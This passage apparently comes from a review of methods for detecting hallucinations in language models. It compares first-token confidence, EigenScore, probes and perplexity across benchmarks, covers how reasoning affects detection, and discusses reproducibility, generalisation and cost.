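For short factual answers, the model's probabilities for a single token can match ten sampled answers. Gabriel and Wang compute first-token confidence from the 100 most likely candidates for the first meaningful token of an answer. They rescale the candidates' probabilities $p_i$ to sum to 1 and calculate

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{1}{\log 100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i\log\frac{1}{p_i}$$

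The confidence is 1 if one candidate token has all the probability, 0.85 if two are equally likely, and 0.50 if ten are. The idea is that the first token of an answer such as "Canberra" already commits the model to a particular entity, so the model's uncertainty shows before it generates the rest of the answer.

They compared this with semantic agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that mean the same as the original answer. Over the same three models and two question sets as in their length test, first-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820 and semantic agreement 0.793. The difference was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so the two methods seem about equally good. Combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests that most of the information in the ten samples is already in the first token's probabilities.

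Gabriel and Wang did not test EigenScore, but like semantic entropy it measures disagreement among samples, and Wang and colleagues found that the two perform almost equally well. First-token confidence is thus a natural baseline for EigenScore and for single-pass spectral scores. It needs no hidden states, labels or extra answers. However, it cannot detect false answers that the model gives with high probability, and it is less suited to long answers, where errors can come well after the first token. Gabriel and Wang also left out perplexity, so their study does not show whether first-token confidence works better than an average over all tokens.

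### Quantised models and supplied answers

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on a cheaper graphics card. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight. Linear probes on the best layer had AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 on four datasets, and EigenScore had 0.433 to 0.529. The study did not test the models at full precision, so it does not show whether quantisation lowers the probes' AUROC.

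The comparison with EigenScore is uninformative. The datasets supplied the answers, and three of the four paired each prompt with one true and one false answer. EigenScore again measured only the model's uncertainty about the prompt, which is the same for both answers. The paper acknowledges this mismatch and predicts that sampling methods will do better when a model's own answers are judged.

The probes' scores look inflated too. The synthetic dataset's 400 statements draw on only 78 facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, so many facts in the test data almost certainly also appeared in training. This makes the near-perfect AUROCs on that dataset weak evidence of a general truth signal. On TruthfulQA, the hardest of the four datasets, the linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.915.

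In one study, a training-free score did well on only one of four datasets. The score was the entropy of the last token's attention weights, which is high when attention spreads over many tokens. On HaluEval, the first layer's entropy had an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. On the other three datasets, the best of the three layers tested never exceeded 0.774. The paper suggests that attention concentrates on the supplied evidence when it supports the answer. Answer length is another possible explanation, since a longer text gives the last token more tokens to attend to. Length alone nearly separated hallucinated from non-hallucinated answers in Dahlem and colleagues' HaluEval sample.

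### Reasoning before the answer

Detectors may also work less well with chain-of-thought prompting, where a model reasons step by step before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) first measured how well the probability of the chosen option predicts errors on multiple-choice questions.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, direct / reasoning | AUROC, direct / reasoning |
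|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% / 97.7% | 0.860 / 0.774 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MMLU | 80.8% / 91.6% | 0.800 / 0.761 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% / 87.9% | 0.782 / 0.702 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU | 54.6% / 77.4% | 0.718 / 0.642 |

Reasoning made the models more accurate and their remaining errors harder to detect. The model has usually reached an option in its reasoning before it writes its final choice, so the probability of that option reflects how well it fits the reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong.

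The size of the effect on ARC-Challenge is uncertain because Llama made only about 27 errors there after reasoning. Reasoning also corrects many mistakes, probably those where the model had the lowest confidence, so part of the fall in AUROC may come from losing the errors that were easiest to detect. Testing whether reasoning makes a given error harder to detect would require tracking the questions that the model gets wrong both with and without reasoning.

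Cheng and colleagues then tested existing detectors, including EigenScore and the scores from *LLM-Check*, on open questions and news summaries. Methods that check whether sampled answers agree held up better when models reasoned before answering than methods based on internal states or on asking the model about its own answer. The more elaborate detectors also lost their usual advantage over perplexity. Sampling may hold up better because each sample can follow a different line of reasoning, which leads an uncertain model to different conclusions. Most published results for spectral scores come from models that answer directly, so they may overstate performance on models that reason first.

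### Why re-runs fall short of the original results

Three datasets appear in both Chen and colleagues' original paper and OpenHalDet. For each, the table lists the original AUROC with LLaMA-7B, followed by Li and colleagues' result with Llama 3.1-8B.

| Method | CoQA | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.804 / 0.649 | 0.815 / 0.734 | 0.827 / 0.730 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.748 / 0.672 | 0.749 / 0.751 | 0.826 / 0.759 |
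| Perplexity | 0.641 / 0.781 | 0.575 / 0.756 | 0.836 / 0.910 |

Lexical similarity helps to separate the causes. It compares the text of the sampled answers, so the choice of layer and token cannot affect it. It still fell by about 0.07 on CoQA and TriviaQA, which must come from the sampling, the labels or the model. EigenScore fell further than lexical similarity on all three datasets, by 0.03 to 0.08. The last layer and averaged tokens probably explain much of that extra loss. (SQuAD is the least reliable comparison because OpenHalDet uses a later version that adds unanswerable questions.)

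Labels are a likely cause of the shared drop, since EigenScore also fell when Janiak and colleagues replaced word-overlap labels with a judge model's. But that change barely affected perplexity with Llama, while here perplexity rose by 0.07 to 0.18, so the labels cannot explain all of the differences. Llama 3.1-8B is also an instruction-tuned model from a later generation, and its token probabilities may be more informative about its errors. No study has changed the settings, labels and model one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

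HaloScope's drop is larger. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.786 in the original paper, 0.595 in OpenHalDet and 0.51 in *PARALLAX*. Neither benchmark uses the layers and scoring that Du and colleagues recommend, so these re-runs are stronger evidence that the method is fragile than that the original result was wrong. However, HaloScope also did poorly in Bazarova and colleagues' tests, which tuned its settings on labelled answers.

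Results from re-runs of supervised probes differ just as much. On HaluEval, probes in the style of SAPLMA score 0.54 in *PARALLAX*, where the prompt contained both answers; 0.856 in OpenHalDet with Llama 3.1-8B, where the model wrote the answer; and 0.997 or more in the study of quantised models, where the dataset supplied a single answer. It is therefore hard to judge the difficulty of the detection problem from the dataset's name alone.

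### Probes on data they were not trained on

OpenHalDet trains and tests each probe on the same dataset, while training-free scores need no training data. Averaged over all 17 datasets, SAPLMA leads perplexity by 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. SAPLMA would lose this lead if its score fell by the same amount on data unlike its training data.

*PARALLAX* found a larger loss when it trained DRIFT on each of the six corpora and tested it on the others. The 30 AUROCs average 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Only two exceed 0.6, and the highest is 0.725, for a probe trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench. Probes trained on MedHallu, the legal questions and RAGTruth scored between 0.31 and 0.35 on HaluBench, so they usually ranked sound answers as more suspicious than hallucinated ones.

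Some of these probes had learned little that could transfer, though. In the same experiment, DRIFT scored below 0.5 on three of the six corpora even after training on them. It scored 0.804 on HaluBench, compared with 0.915 in the main results, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, obtained much better results on RAGTruth, a corpus that *PARALLAX* calls unsolved. An observer model reads the document, question and answer. They average its hidden states at a middle layer over the answer's tokens, reduce the result to 512 components and train a logistic regression on them. Across four observers, the AUROC on 2,700 test answers ranged from 0.879 to 0.894.

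The amount of training data probably explains much of this difference. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 human-labelled answers, while *PARALLAX* trained a DRIFT probe with 49,164 inputs on about 400. Even with 15,090 examples, the observer probes overfitted until the researchers limited the probes' capacity, which reduced the gap between training and test AUROC from 0.09–0.20 to about 0.01.

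The labels also mattered more than the choice of observer. When the researchers directly asked the same four models whether any part of the answer was unsupported, the AUROC was only 0.42 to 0.73.

Six models generated the RAGTruth answers, and their rates of unsupported content range from 9% for GPT-4 to over 50%. A probe could therefore gain from recognising which model produced an answer. Rathmayr and colleagues tested this by leaving one model's answers out of the training data, and the AUROC fell by only about 0.02. The probe also worked within each type of task, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84 for summaries and 0.86 to 0.88 for answers based on structured data. Leaving out a model gives good evidence that a probe can handle text from an unfamiliar model, but it is a milder test than a new corpus because the tasks and annotation rules stay the same.

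### Cost, labels and accuracy

Sampling extra answers is the slowest part of detection. Li and colleagues timed each method on up to 100 answers with Llama 3.2-3B. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds, while EigenScore took 434 seconds, nearly all of which was spent generating the extra answers. If an application already samples several answers for another purpose, calculating EigenScore adds only about 8 milliseconds per question.

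For the first eight methods in the table, the last column gives the average over OpenHalDet's 17 datasets, shown as a range across its four main models. The other two results come from separate tests, so they are not directly comparable. "Sign only" means labels were used only to determine whether high or low scores suggest a hallucination.

| Method | Extra answers | Correctness labels | Seconds per 100 answers | AUROC |
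|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | Sign only | 4.5 | 0.65–0.73 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 5 | Sign only | 435 | 0.65–0.68 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 5 | Sign only | 441 | 0.62–0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | Sign only | 444 | 0.58–0.62 |
| EigenScore | 5 | Sign only | 434 | 0.61–0.65 |
| HaloScope | 0 | Settings and sign | 4.8 | 0.58–0.61 |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 60% of each dataset | 4.6 | 0.73–0.78 |
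| MIND, trained with labels | 0 | 60% of each dataset | 84 | 0.74–0.76 |
| First-token confidence | 0 | None | Not reported | 0.82 on short factual questions |
| Observer probe | 0 | 15,090 answers | 6–20 | 0.88–0.89 on RAGTruth |

The number of labels a probe needs varies widely. In *PARALLAX*, SAPLMA came close to its best TruthfulQA result with 250 labelled answers. OpenHalDet's timing runs suggest that a few dozen are too few. These runs used at most 100 answers per dataset, which left about 60 for training the probes. SAPLMA averaged 0.583 on four datasets, compared with 0.725 on the same four in the full evaluation. Perplexity scored 0.773 in the timing runs. The timing-run scores are rough because each dataset had only about 20 test answers, and choosing the sign afterwards inflates all of them, including SAPLMA's already low 0.583.
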